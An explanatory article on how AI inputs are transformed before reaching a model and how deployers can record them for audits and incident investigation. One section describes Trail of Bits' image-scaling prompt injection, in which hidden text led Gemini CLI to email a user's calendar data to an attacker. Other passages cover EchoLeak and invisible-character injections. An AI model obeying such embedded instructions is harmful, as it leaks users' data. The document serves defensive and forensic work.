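# Logging and Disclosing Exactly What an AI System Was Shown

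## What the model receives and who can see it

A language model is a program that takes in text, and often images, and generates text in reply. Most people use one through other software, such as a chat window, a workplace assistant or a coding tool. That software assembles the model's input by converting files, adding instructions, inserting search results and dropping older parts of the conversation. An *input record* is stored evidence from which someone can later reproduce or check the final input. It is most clearly useful for investigating errors. If a model misses a deadline on page three of a document, it may have overlooked the deadline, or the software may never have passed on that page, and nobody can tell which happened from the answer alone.

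Responsibility for the software is often divided between the *provider*, which develops the model or system, and the *deployer*, which puts it to use. One organisation may do both.

### One question about a scanned letter

Suppose an employee of an insurance company gives the firm's AI assistant a four-page letter, scanned to PDF, and asks what deadline the letter sets for a reply. The insurer built the assistant on Claude, a model made by Anthropic, and accesses it through Anthropic's API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. This makes the insurer the deployer and Anthropic the provider. The letter and the typed question are the *raw input*, meaning whatever a user, file or tool supplied before any processing. *Preprocessing* is every change made to that input before it reaches the model.

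The insurer's software makes the first changes to the input. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the word *scaffolding* for code that structures a model's inputs and outputs and manages its interactions with users and tools. Here the scaffolding places a *system prompt* before the question. System prompts are standing instructions from a developer or deployer, and they take precedence over the user's words (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026, *Who Controls the Conversation?*). The insurer might use one to tell the model to write formally and give no legal advice.

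The next step is *retrieval*. The software searches the insurer's files, picks out passages that look relevant (perhaps two earlier emails from the sender) and adds them to the prompt. Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, has a similar step that Microsoft calls "grounding". Copilot looks up data that the user has permission to open, adds it to the prompt and sends the resulting "grounded prompt" to the model. According to Microsoft's guidance for users, the added data can come from emails, chats, meetings or the web.

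The software also sends the conversation so far. According to *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), most chat systems keep nothing between turns, and the model's only memory is the history sent again with each question. If the employee asked about another claim an hour ago in the same chat, the software sends that exchange too.

The insurer's software sends all of this as one request, and Anthropic's servers then change it again. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, they turn each page of the PDF into an image, extract the page's text and supply the two together. They also add wording if the insurer offers the model *tools*, which are functions that the model can ask software to run, such as a database lookup. The insurer has to describe these tools in its request. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the API then builds a special system prompt that contains an opening sentence written by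 Anthropic, formatting instructions and the tool descriptions, followed by the insurer's own system prompt.

Finally, software splits the text into *tokens*, the units a model processes. For example, "unbelievable" might become something like "un", "believe" and "able" (*Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25*, 2025). In Anthropic's *Token counting*, a two-word greeting with a four-word system prompt comes to 14 tokens. A seven-word question about the weather comes to 403, and nearly all of the difference comes from the description of a single weather tool and the wording that goes with it. Models also split text differently, so a stored text determines the token sequence only if the record also names the model. The same prompt yields roughly 30 percent more tokens on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models than on its models before Claude Opus 4.7.

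The *model input* is the final sequence of tokens and image data that the model processes in one call. The *context window* is the most that a model can take in one call, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the text that fits there as defining everything the model can "see". Anthropic accepts up to 600 PDF pages in a request, or 100 if the window is under a million tokens. When a long session runs out of room, a common remedy is *compaction*, which replaces earlier parts of the session with a shorter summary.

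A single question can produce several model inputs. Suppose the letter cites a claim number and the model returns a request to look it up instead of an answer. The scaffolding runs the lookup, appends the *tool result* to everything so far, and calls the model again. A record of the employee's question has to cover both calls, because the deadline in the final answer may have come from the claims database rather than the letter.

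### Who holds which version

| Version | What it contains in the example | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | The PDF and the typed question | The employee, who has the original file and the chat display |
| Deployer's request | The PDF and question, plus system prompt, retrieved emails, earlier turns and tool descriptions | The insurer, if its software saves requests |
| Model input | Tokens and image data after the provider's conversions, additions and cuts | Anthropic, if anyone |

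The request a deployer sends can differ greatly from the input the model receives, and a deployer could easily mistake one for the other. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional setting under which the API replaces old tool results with placeholders before the prompt reaches Claude, while the deployer's software keeps the unmodified history. In one worked example, this reduces a conversation from 70,000 tokens to 25,000. The API's response includes the number of tool results and tokens cleared, so a deployer that stores responses and settings along with its requests could probably work out what was removed.

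The provider can also add material to the model's input. When Claude uses web search, Anthropic runs the search on its own infrastructure and returns the cited results in the same response. The retrieved text is not part of the deployer's request.

Some additions are harder to detect. Ezell and colleagues observe that a model reached through an API may have no system prompt at all, but an informal test by the programmer Simon Willison suggests that one older model, OpenAI's GPT-5, did have one. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) reports asking the model for the current date through the API and getting the right one. When Willison supplied a system prompt that read only "speak french", the model gave the date again, in French. A model has no clock, so OpenAI was very likely adding text of its own, though the test doesn't reliably show what else that text contained. The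 May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Token counting* also mentioned tokens "added automatically by Anthropic for system optimizations", for which customers do not pay. A deployer may know roughly how long the model input was without knowing all of its contents.

The provider's servers must hold the model input while the call runs, but the provider may discard it afterwards. Ezell and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers *zero data retention*, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing, apart from stated exceptions. The model input may therefore no longer exist a day later. By contrast, an organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can copy the tokens as they go in.

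The *capture point* is where in the processing chain someone takes the copy, and it limits what the copy can prove. A copy from the employee's browser is evidence of what the employee typed, and one from the insurer's outgoing traffic is evidence of what the insurer requested. Only a copy from the last step before the model, or enough information to recompute that step exactly, is evidence of what Claude received.

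### Why a chat transcript is not an input record

The chat display shows the employee's question, the answer, and perhaps the letter's file name. It doesn't show the system prompt, and it may well omit the retrieved emails and the database lookup. Asking the assistant for the missing material doesn't solve this because, according to Neumann and colleagues, most platforms instruct their models to conceal the system prompt.

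Even when a company publishes its system prompt, readers need to know which version was in use on a given date. Neumann and colleagues reproduce edits to the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 9 July 2025 xAI deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and on 12 July it added a similar one. If two people had typed the same question on 10 and 13 July, Grok would have received different system prompts, but the question in their transcripts would have been the same.

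Some coding tools also add instructions that the user did not write. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) reports that the agent Antigravity adds a system prompt that users neither see nor control. A researcher who compares two models through two services may therefore also be comparing the services' hidden prompts, and the study recommends that anyone auditing outputs first establish what the service adds. Willison (2026) describes a feature of OpenAI's Codex agent that appears to work by automatically inserting instructions at the end of a turn.

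A transcript can also contain more than the model was shown. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) presents a coding agent whose scaffolding, which Lewis calls a harness, keeps a complete record of each run but gives the model a smaller, changing view of it. In one run, a tool returned 26,684 characters. At a later step, the model's view contained only a 512-character version, while the record kept the full result. Anyone who had only the record would wrongly conclude that the model still had the full result at that step.

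What a model is shown can affect how many tasks it completes. Using the same model and a context window of 20,480 tokens, Lewis's agent solved 43 of 169 programming tasks when the model received the growing history in full, and 72 when the scaffolding shortened older results and applied other aids. Those aids included a detector for repeated failures, so the shorter view may account for only part of the gain.

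Ordinary users run into this problem too. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller game with Claude that ran to more than six thousand messages in one chat, which the app compacted at least six times. After a compaction in late September 2026, the model was missing events from a few scenes earlier and guessed one of them wrongly. When asked what it could still see, it replied that it had a brief summary and its own note files. This is one person's account, and a model's description of its own input is weak evidence, but the account is consistent with how compaction works.

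*LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of this kind, gives a good reason not to substitute published documentation for the record. Documentation describes what the developer intended rather than what occurred, and changes to training, retrieval or prompts may since have made the running system differ from its documentation.

### What different readers need from the record

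The employee with the scanned letter wants to know whether the assistant read the whole letter. Answering this requires comparing the file with the model input for that call. If the file had four pages and all four reached the model as legible images, nothing was missing. The employee doesn't need to see the insurer's system prompt, and a one-line notice in the chat might be enough.

An auditor or incident investigator needs far more information to establish what caused an action. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers a bank whose chatbot gave a customer unsuitable financial advice. The bank has to establish which model version was running, with what configuration and on whose approval. Without a trail, its staff would have to reconstruct those facts from memory. For software that acts as well as answers, the text of the input matters at least as much.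 EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could lead the model to disclose confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues point out that an investigator would also need the email as Copilot received it, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. They argue that reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs. An investigator who has these can attempt a *replay*, running the recorded input through the same model again and comparing the outputs.

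In court, a judge has to decide whether a record is authentic, meaning that it is what its holder claims, and whether it is complete. A *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from data, helps detect tampering because it changes if the data change. A *tamper-evident log* is built so that later alterations or deletions can be detected. Neither helps with material that was never recorded.

How much that gap matters depends on the dispute. Koebler (2026), in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, reports on a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people, in which ChatGPT prompts revealed how an expert witness had produced a report. The issue there was what a person had asked for, so the typed words were the evidence that mattered. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* warns that people who ask chatbots about health or legal worries face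 the same risk. But if the insurer's customer sued over a missed deadline, the typed question would settle very little, because the dispute would be about what the assistant had received.

Even a perfect input record does not explain why the model responded as it did. In the bank case, staff with a full audit trail must still analyse logs and interview colleagues to find out why the customer got that advice. Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and an investigator may have that text too, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the reasoning that produced the output. A model may also fail to use information in its input. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* notes that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens in the window grows. If the record shows that the model received page three of the letter but the answer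 omits the deadline, an investigator can rule out the software that passed the page on, but still does not know why the model omitted the deadline.

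## How an input changes before the model reads it

Some changes to an input follow published rules, so anyone who has the original file can repeat them. Others depend on what a database contained on a particular day, or on a summary a model wrote once, and only a stored copy can show the result. Providers also make changes that their customers never see. An outsider (anyone without access to the provider's servers) can therefore recover more about some steps than about others.

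### How Anthropic shrinks an image

Large images cost more to process, so software often shrinks them first. When a deployer sends an image to Claude through the API, Anthropic's servers do the shrinking. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the rule, with code. Claude processes an image in square patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and each patch counts as one *visual token*. The cost of an image is

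visual tokens = ceil(width / 28) × ceil(height / 28)

where "ceil" means rounding up, because a patch that the image only partly fills still costs a full token.

On Anthropic's standard tier, an image may be at most 1,568 pixels on each side and use at most 1,568 visual tokens. If an image exceeds either limit, the servers shrink it to the largest size that meets both and keeps its proportions. They then pad every image, whether or not it was shrunk, with blank pixels at the right and bottom until each side is a multiple of 28.

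Suppose the insurance employee scans page three of the letter, an A4 page, as an image at 130 dots per inch. The scan measures 1075×1520 pixels. It is well over the visual token limit even though both sides are under 1,568 pixels, because it needs 39 columns and 55 rows of patches, and 39 × 55 = 2,145 visual tokens.

The servers therefore reduce the scan to 924×1307, which needs 33 columns and 47 rows, or 1,551 tokens. An image one step larger, at 925×1308, would need a 34th column and use 1,598 tokens, which is too many. The new width is a multiple of 28, so only the height needs padding, and nine rows of blank pixels bring it to 1316. Claude receives a 924×1316 image in which the page fills the top 1,307 rows of pixels.

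The reduced page has about a quarter fewer pixels than the scan. Ordinary print would probably still be readable, but a faint stamp or a footnote might not be. Anthropic's *Vision* warns that resizing can make text less legible.

Another Claude model may receive the same scan at full size. Anthropic puts Claude 4.7 and later models on a high-resolution tier, whose limits are 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 visual tokens. At 2,145 tokens, the scan is well within these limits, so the servers only pad it to 1092×1540 pixels. A stored copy of the scan is therefore not enough to determine what the model received unless the record also names the model. The token count in the API's response is a rough check, since the two versions of the scan differ by almost 600 tokens.

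### Refusing an oversized image

An outsider can use Anthropic's code to work out the dimensions of the reduced image but not its exact pixels, because there are several ways to shrink an image and the page doesn't specify which one Anthropic's servers use. A deployer can avoid the problem by shrinking the image before sending it and keeping the smaller version.

If someone later changes the scanner or the model, the servers may start shrinking images again without anyone noticing. To prevent this, a deployer can set `"oversized_image": "error"` on each image. Anthropic's API then rejects any request whose image is too large and returns the largest dimensions that would fit. For example, if a deployer sends a 1920×1080 screenshot to a standard-tier model, the error message gives 1456×819 as the size to use. The default, `"downsize"`, shrinks the image and continues.

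If a request with this setting succeeds, the deployer knows that the servers did not resize the image. They may still have padded it, converted its format or corrected its orientation. The setting covers only the images that the deployer marks, so one request can contain a protected scan and an unprotected logo. The API also rejects a marked image whose dimensions it cannot determine.

None of this works for PDFs, and the insurer's letter was originally a PDF. The resizing rule needs a width and height in pixels, but a PDF page has only a paper size until software draws it as an image. Anthropic's servers draw it at dimensions the customer does not control, so the customer can't apply the rule. The rejection setting isn't available for the PDF as a whole either. A deployer that needed certainty could draw the pages itself and send them as marked images, but it would then also have to supply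 the text that Anthropic normally extracts from a PDF.

### Other providers' image rules

OpenAI also publishes its rules, but it uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and lets the developer choose a level of detail. Under its October 2026 rules, GPT-6 Astra by default receives an image at its original dimensions unless one side exceeds 65,535 pixels. If the image would need more than 30,000 patches, the API rejects it. At the "high" level, the servers shrink an image to at most 2,500 patches, so "high" can give the model less detail than the default. At "low", they fit the image within 512 by 512 pixels.

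The employee's scan needs 34 × 48 = 1,632 patches, so it reaches GPT-6 Astra at full size unless the deployer chooses "low". OpenAI multiplies patches by 1.2 for billing, so the bill would show about 1,959 tokens for the page. Anyone using the bill to check the image size must first divide the token count by 1.2. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* also calculates the resized dimensions for a given model and detail level.

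These rules change over time. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Images and vision* listed a limit of 1,536 patches for GPT-5.2 at high detail, which would have reduced the scan to roughly 1024×1448. By October the listed limit was 6,144, which would not shrink the scan. OpenAI may have changed the processing or only corrected its documentation. Either way, an outsider needs to know which rule applied on the day of the call.

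| Model and setting | Size of the 1075×1520 scan after resizing, before any padding |
|---|---|
| Claude, standard tier | 924×1307 |
| Claude, high-resolution tier | 1075×1520 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default or "high" | 1075×1520 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | About 362×512 |
| GPT-5.2, "high", June 2026 rule | About 1024×1448 |
| GPT-5.2, "high", October 2026 rule | 1075×1520 |

Other companies process images differently. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, cuts a detailed image into tiles of 512×512 pixels and adds a small preview of the whole. It shrinks a 10,000×20,000 image to 1024×2048 and cuts that into eight tiles, so the model receives nine pictures, including the preview. Google's *Media resolution* gives only approximate token budgets for Gemini, such as a default of 1,120 tokens for an image, and no formula for pixel dimensions, so an outsider can't recompute what Gemini received.

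Some steps become known only because customers investigate them. *OpenAI must document the input image pricing of gpt-image-2 (so I did)*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports a developer's inference that an image-editing model enlarges small images to a canvas of 1,024 pixels before the published steps begin. This is one person's reconstruction, but it suggests that published rules can leave out a step.

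### When shrinking reveals hidden text

Shrinking an image can reveal words that nobody could see in the original. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but show written instructions after a system shrinks them. The model then reads those instructions as part of its input.

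The company demonstrated the attack on the following systems:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI, Google's platform for developers, running a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's API, through a separate command-line program
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the hidden text led the assistant to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The attack also relied on a default configuration that approved such actions without asking the user. Trail of Bits believes the weakness extends well beyond the systems it tested.

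The most worrying result for record-keeping came from Vertex AI Studio, the platform's visual interface, which displayed the original image while the model read the reduced copy. A screenshot of that session and the uploaded file would both have shown a harmless-looking image. An investigator would have needed the reduced image, or the exact shrinking method, to find the instructions. Software libraries implement the common methods differently, and Trail of Bits had to run its own tests to identify each system's method.

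The company recommended limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users a preview whenever software changes an image. Some vendors have since moved towards the first recommendation. Anthropic has a setting that rejects large images instead of shrinking them, although shrinking remains the default and Anthropic presents the setting as a way to keep image coordinates accurate. OpenAI's newer models keep most images at their original dimensions by default. Google, which made most of the affected products, now lets developers choose a resolution for each image sent to Gemini 3 and 4 models, but its guide lists no option to reject a large image or preview the reduced one.

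### Documents and invisible text

Converting a document can remove whole categories of content. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, the model in the Claude app receives both the text and the visual elements of a PDF of up to 100 pages, but only the text of a PDF of 101 to 1,000 pages. A scanned page is a picture of text, so a 101-page scan might give the model almost nothing to read unless some program has already recognised the text and stored it in the file, or Anthropic's software does so.

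Anthropic's app also drops pictures from non-PDF documents, because it extracts only their text, and OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same limit for Word files and presentations sent through its API. If the insurer's customer had pasted a photograph of the damage into a Word document, neither model would have received it. The user can check for this by comparing the file type with the published rule, and can avoid the problem in both cases by converting the file to PDF first.

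OpenAI passes on up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet in a spreadsheet, along with information about the headers and a model-written summary. If a sheet has 5,000 rows of claims, an outsider can work out that the extract left out the last 4,000, but can't reliably regenerate the summary, because a model may word it differently each time. For PDFs, OpenAI supplies both text and page images. If the developer doesn't choose a level of detail, models from GPT-5.6 onwards get high detail and earlier ones get low.

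Text extraction can also add material that a human reader never saw. A program that extracts a file's contents treats white letters on a white background as ordinary text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters with no visible shape, such as the zero-width space. An attacker can use hidden text to pass instructions to a model. Invisible characters can also get into a document by accident, such as when someone copies text from a web page.

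A printout or screenshot loses all these characters, while the original file keeps them. Some software removes them before the model reads the text, and some passes them on. An outsider who has the original file and the same version of the extraction software can repeat the step to see whether the characters were removed. In a case like EchoLeak, where an email carried hidden instructions, a printed copy would be nearly useless.

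### Sound and video

If a model accepts only text, software has to transcribe speech first. The transcript loses tone of voice, may lose pauses or background noise, and can contain mistakes. If an insurance customer says "the fifteenth" and the software writes "the fiftieth", the model never receives the right date. Transcribing the recording again may not reproduce the error, particularly if the vendor has updated the software, so the record needs to include the transcript the model received.

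Some models take in sound directly, so the tone of voice can reach them. Google converts audio for Gemini into 25 tokens a second at every resolution setting, but an outsider knows only how many tokens the recording produced.

Software normally converts a video into still frames before giving it to the model, which can lose moments as well as detail. If it took one frame a second, a ten-minute video would yield 600 frames, and an event lasting half a second could fall between two of them. Google allows 70 tokens for each frame by default, or 280 if the developer chooses high resolution for reading small text. A default frame gets a sixteenth of the tokens of a default image, so print that is legible in a photograph may be unreadable in a video of the same page.

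A separate setting controls which parts of a video Google loads, and one of the options is "agentic processing". An outsider who had the video file and the resolution setting would still not know which frames Gemini received. Deployers that choose the frames themselves can log each frame's timestamp, and anyone with the video could then extract the same frames.

### Retrieval and truncation

When documents are too long for the context window, software has to leave some of the text out, which is called *truncation*. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one rule for this, for models with a context window of 128,000 tokens. If the uploaded documents total less than 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT includes them in full. If a single document is longer than that, ChatGPT includes the first 110,000 tokens, and the model can reach the rest only through search.

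With several documents, the rule can shorten a file that would easily have fitted by itself. ChatGPT first divides 55,000 tokens equally among the documents, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what remains of each. Suppose a user uploads a contract of 30,000 tokens and a case file of 200,000. In the first round, each gets 27,500. The contract has 2,500 tokens left and the case file has 172,500, so the contract gets only about 800 of the second 55,000. Roughly the last 1,700 tokens of the contract are left out, and the user probably wouldn't know.

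An outsider who has the files and the rule that applied at the time can repeat that calculation. OpenAI warns that the details may change without notice, so the published rule may differ from the one used in an older conversation.

The passages that the search adds are much harder to reconstruct, and only a copy of them shows for certain what the model received. ChatGPT stores the text of large uploads in a private index. For each question, the model writes one or more search phrases, and the system looks for passages with the same words or a similar meaning. Some of the models that OpenAI describes run one search per question, while others typically run two or three and adjust each phrase based on the earlier results. An outsider would need the same index and phrases to repeat the retrieval exactly. The insurer's own search is also hard to repeat because its files change every day.

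### Clearing and summarising a long conversation

Conversations can also outgrow the context window. Anthropic's optional setting for clearing old tool results is fairly easy to retrace because it follows a fixed order. According to Anthropic, clearing starts by default when the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and the servers remove the oldest results first and keep the three most recent. If the response shows that the servers cleared eight results, a deployer with the full history can identify them as the oldest eight, excluding results from any tools it exempted, but may not know the wording of the placeholders that replaced them.

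Claude's written reasoning from earlier turns can also be dropped from the input. How much stays depends on the deployer's settings or, if the deployer hasn't chosen any, on the model.

Compaction is harder to retrace because it replaces the old turns with new text. In an example from Anthropic, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to a summary of two or three thousand. Under the standard instructions for one version of the feature, the model should keep decisions, errors and any promises made to the user. Anthropic nevertheless says compaction is a poor fit for tasks that need precise recall of early details. If the insurance employee mentioned a deadline in the morning, the summary the model reads in the afternoon may reword it or leave it out.

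Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes three ways to produce the summary: the deployer can request one from Claude, set a token threshold at which the API produces one automatically, or use its own summarising software. The deployer can also keep the most recent turns word for word. In each case the deployer receives or produces the summary and can keep it. The deployer may hold the only copy. Anthropic's *Compaction* states that, for customers with zero data retention, Anthropic does not store data from this feature after returning the response.

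OpenAI's version leaves customers with less they can read. Its servers replace earlier context with an encrypted item that, according to OpenAI, is "not intended to be human-interpretable". A forum thread, *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, quotes OpenAI documentation for one form of the feature, which keeps the user's messages word for word and replaces the assistant's replies, the tool calls and their results with the encrypted item.

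A deployer can store this item and send it back in the next request, but cannot read it. If the deadline came from the claims database, the deployer's logs would contain the original database result, but nobody at the insurer could tell whether the deadline remained after compaction.

A *gateway*, software that passes requests from a deployer to one or more providers, can also produce the summary. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a gateway that leaves compaction to Anthropic's servers when the request goes to Anthropic. For some other providers, the gateway gets a summary from a separate model and inserts it at the start of the system prompt. If the insurer copied its requests before they reached the gateway, its record would not include that summary.

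Inspect, a model-testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, has an option that leaves compaction (compressing the conversation) to the provider. According to the institute, the compressed conversation is in a form specific to that provider. Testers who use this option save tokens but may give up a readable copy of what the model received.

### Stored memories, inserted instructions and rewritten prompts

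Some assistants store notes about a user or a project and add them to later conversations. Claude has a tool for writing such notes to files. When a conversation is close to the point where the servers would clear old results, Anthropic automatically warns Claude to save anything important. This warning is added to the model's input, although the user neither typed nor requested it. The notes also change over time, so a copy made a month later may differ from what the model read. The record therefore needs either the text the model read or a reliable history of the file.

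Coding assistants load instructions in a similar way. In an example session for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the user types a 45-token request, and the software also loads a 1,800-token file of project conventions. Anthropic marks this file as hidden from the user's view of the session, though the user can open it on their own computer. A log of the typed request alone would capture only a small fraction of the instructions Claude received. Programmers usually keep old versions of project files, so this addition would be fairly easy to recover.

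A provider can insert instructions on its own servers, like the hidden system prompt that Willison inferred for GPT-5. These instructions are much harder to recover, because tests and token counts do not reliably reveal the exact wording.

Some systems also rewrite the user's request. In an example from OpenAI's *Image generation*, a developer asks GPT-6 Astra for a picture of a cat hugging an otter. GPT-6 Astra calls an image tool, which passes the job to a separate image model. The image model therefore works from a request that GPT-6 Astra has prepared, which may add or omit details. If the picture is wrong, either model could be at fault. An investigator would need both the user's words and the intermediate request, and could not rely on GPT-6 Astra to produce the same request again.

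### Tokens and changes of model

In the last step, the provider's servers split the text into tokens. For open-weight models, anyone can download the *tokeniser*, the program that does the splitting, and reproduce the sequence exactly. OpenAI offers a public tokeniser tool for estimating a document's length. Anthropic's token-counting service returns only the number of tokens, but a large difference between the expected and reported counts still suggests that something was added or removed. A match is weaker evidence that nothing changed, because two different texts can have the same number of tokens.

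Almost every recomputation described so far depends on knowing which model answered, and the model can change without the user noticing. Anthropic mentions a trial feature called server-side fallback, and its API accepts requests that name several models. Presumably one model can take over if another is unavailable or declines to answer. Anthropic's sample response for PDFs includes the model's name, so a deployer that keeps whole responses has evidence of which model replied. The insurance employee sees only the chat window and may not have that evidence.

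A model's name does not always identify its exact version. OpenAI offers *snapshots*, which are fixed versions of a model that a developer can select to keep its behaviour the same. Some older models have snapshots with a date in the name, such as the 14 April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 mini. But for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists only the plain name "gpt-6-astra". If OpenAI updated the model under that name, a deployer's log would look the same before and after.

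Changing models can affect several earlier steps at once. If a deployer moves from a standard-tier Claude model to a high-resolution one, the scan of page three arrives at full size and the text splits into different tokens. If the deployer moves from an older OpenAI model to GPT-5.6, the default detail for PDF pages rises from low to high. A developer comparing the two models' answers might attribute an improvement to better reasoning when the newer model had also received a clearer image.

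### What an outsider can recover

The table assumes the deployer has kept the original files and its own requests, responses and settings. If the deployer or its gateway made the change, "stored copy" means a copy of the result of that change.

| How to recover the change | Change | Conditions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute it | Image resizing by Anthropic or OpenAI | Needs the model's name, the settings and the rule in force that day; gives dimensions, not exact pixels |
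| Recompute it | Truncation by a published rule | Needs every uploaded file and the rule in force that day |
| Recompute it | Clearing of old tool results by Anthropic | Needs the full history and the counts in the response; placeholder wording may be unknown |
| Recompute it | Text extraction by the deployer | Needs the original file and the same version of the software |
| Recompute it | Tokenisation for an open-weight model | Needs the final text and the model's tokeniser |
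| Find a stored copy | Audio transcripts | A second transcription may differ |
| Find a stored copy | Retrieved passages | The files and the search phrases may have changed |
| Find a stored copy | Readable summaries from compaction | The copy may be in the deployer's or the gateway's logs |
| Find a stored copy | Stored memories and project instructions | Needs the version that the model read |
| Find a stored copy | Rewritten prompts | Possible only if the software returns or logs them |
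| Ask the provider | Page images that the provider makes from a PDF | The customer does not control their dimensions |
| Ask the provider | Image resizing and video selection for Gemini | Google publishes approximate token budgets |
| Ask the provider | Contents of OpenAI's encrypted compaction items | The customer can store an item but not read it |
| Ask the provider | Instructions that the provider inserts | Tests and token counts give only hints |
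| Ask the provider | A model update under an unchanged name | The deployer's log may show no difference |

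## Choosing what to record, and what current tools record by default

A deployer has to decide what to store before anyone knows which call will go wrong. Storing everything costs money and gathers private material in one place, but by default, common monitoring tools keep almost none of what the model read. Ezell and colleagues suggest starting from the possible causes of an incident and asking what information would help an investigator confirm or rule out each one.

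### Working back from possible causes

The framework covers AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and it groups causes into three types. *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same between uses, such as its training, system prompt and scaffolding. *Contextual factors* come from the particular task, such as vague instructions, a database that is down, or a web page with hidden commands. *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking a crucial detail. Ezell and colleagues use this last term for observable mistakes, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

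The insurer's deadline may have been missed because the scaffolding dropped page three of the letter, because the scan was too faint to read, or because the model overlooked a date that it received in clear print.

To tell such explanations apart, investigators need three classes of information. *Activity logs* hold the inputs and outputs of each model and of the software components around it. *System documentation and access* covers version numbers, settings, change logs and, in serious cases, the scaffolding code or the model itself. *Tool information* covers what each tool is, what the agent did with it and what came back. The paper links each item to the causes it can help identify, and in condensed form the links look like this:

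| Information | Causes it can help identify |
|---|---|
| System prompts, logs of scaffolding components, system documentation and change logs, scaffolding code | System factors |
| User prompts, outside information given to the model, everything about the tools | Contextual factors |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions, times and identifiers, settings and model version, access to the model | All three |

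The paper's table seems too strict in marking user prompts and outside information as irrelevant to cognitive errors. Showing that a model overlooked a deadline requires first showing that the deadline was in its input. The table works better as a guide to where to look first than as a reason to leave anything out of the log.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers store, by default, the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the system's other components. The logs should also include times, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data, and identifiers for the model or component. Published incident reports can include a redacted version of the log while the full log stays available to investigators.

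The other components matter because the model's log contains only what reached the model. If a filter removes page three of a four-page letter, the model's log contains the other three pages, and only the filter's input includes the missing one. The paper gives a similar example, in which a programming agent fails to fix a bug because its scaffolding did not pass on all the error messages.

Some information about tools has to be recorded separately because no log of messages contains it. For a shopping site, this includes the cart's contents before, during and after the agent's visit. For a browser, it might include whether the user had accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session, since screenshots of the current page may not show this.

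Ezell and colleagues apply this proposal to the public facts of EchoLeak, but they do not test whether investigators with fuller records find the right cause more often. The reasoning for storing complete inputs is still strong, because a deployer can discard a stored input later but usually can't recreate one it never stored.

### Choosing the capture point

The deployer should take the main copy as late in the chain as it can. For the insurer, this is the request as sent to Anthropic, after the software has filled in the system prompt, added the emails and trimmed the history. If the insurer uses a gateway, it should copy what the gateway sends, because the gateway may also change the request. An organisation that runs its own open-weight model can go further and store the token sequence.

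A late copy doesn't explain why the request contains what it does. Suppose the insurer's search found five emails and a ranking step kept two. The outgoing request contains only those two, so an investigator who wonders why the decisive email was missing also needs the search log. Wang, of the gateway company TrueFoundry, makes the same point in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), writing that gateways can record the model traffic that passes through them, but not planning, searches or tool work inside the application, or calls that take another route. So the deployer needs one authoritative copy from the end of the chain, and smaller logs from the earlier steps to explain it.

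The software should log each request before sending it and add the response afterwards. If it writes everything at the end, the input is lost when a call crashes or times out, and those are often the calls someone wants to examine. The software should also save the exact data it sends. Many programs hold the conversation as a list in memory and keep changing it, so a logging function that reads the list a moment later may save something different from what was sent.

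The deployer should keep the whole response, not just the answer text, because the rest helps show which model replied and what the provider removed or summarised.

### Full copy, reference or hash

For each item in the request, the deployer then chooses how to store it.

| What the deployer stores | What a later reader can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy | Read the item and rebuild the call from it | The record holds whatever private material the item held |
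| A reference to a versioned source, plus the recipe for transforming it | Rebuild the item, if the old version and the software both still exist | One missing step or deleted version breaks it |
| A hash alone | Check whether a copy from somewhere else is identical | If no copy turns up, there is nothing to read |

The deployer should store a full copy of anything that existed only at the time of the call, such as a retrieved passage or a tool result. If a provider returns an encrypted summary, the deployer should store both the summary and the readable history that went into it. The encrypted summary shows what was sent, while the history at least narrows down what the summary could contain.

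References suit material that changes rarely and already has a version history, such as system prompts and tool descriptions. A recipe for recreating an input has to be complete. "Letter.pdf, page 3" is not enough to recreate an image, because the result depends on the resolution, the rendering software and its version, and the file format. Even with all of these recorded, a newer version of the software might change a few pixels, which no reader would notice but which would change the hash. It is safer to keep images as they were sent.

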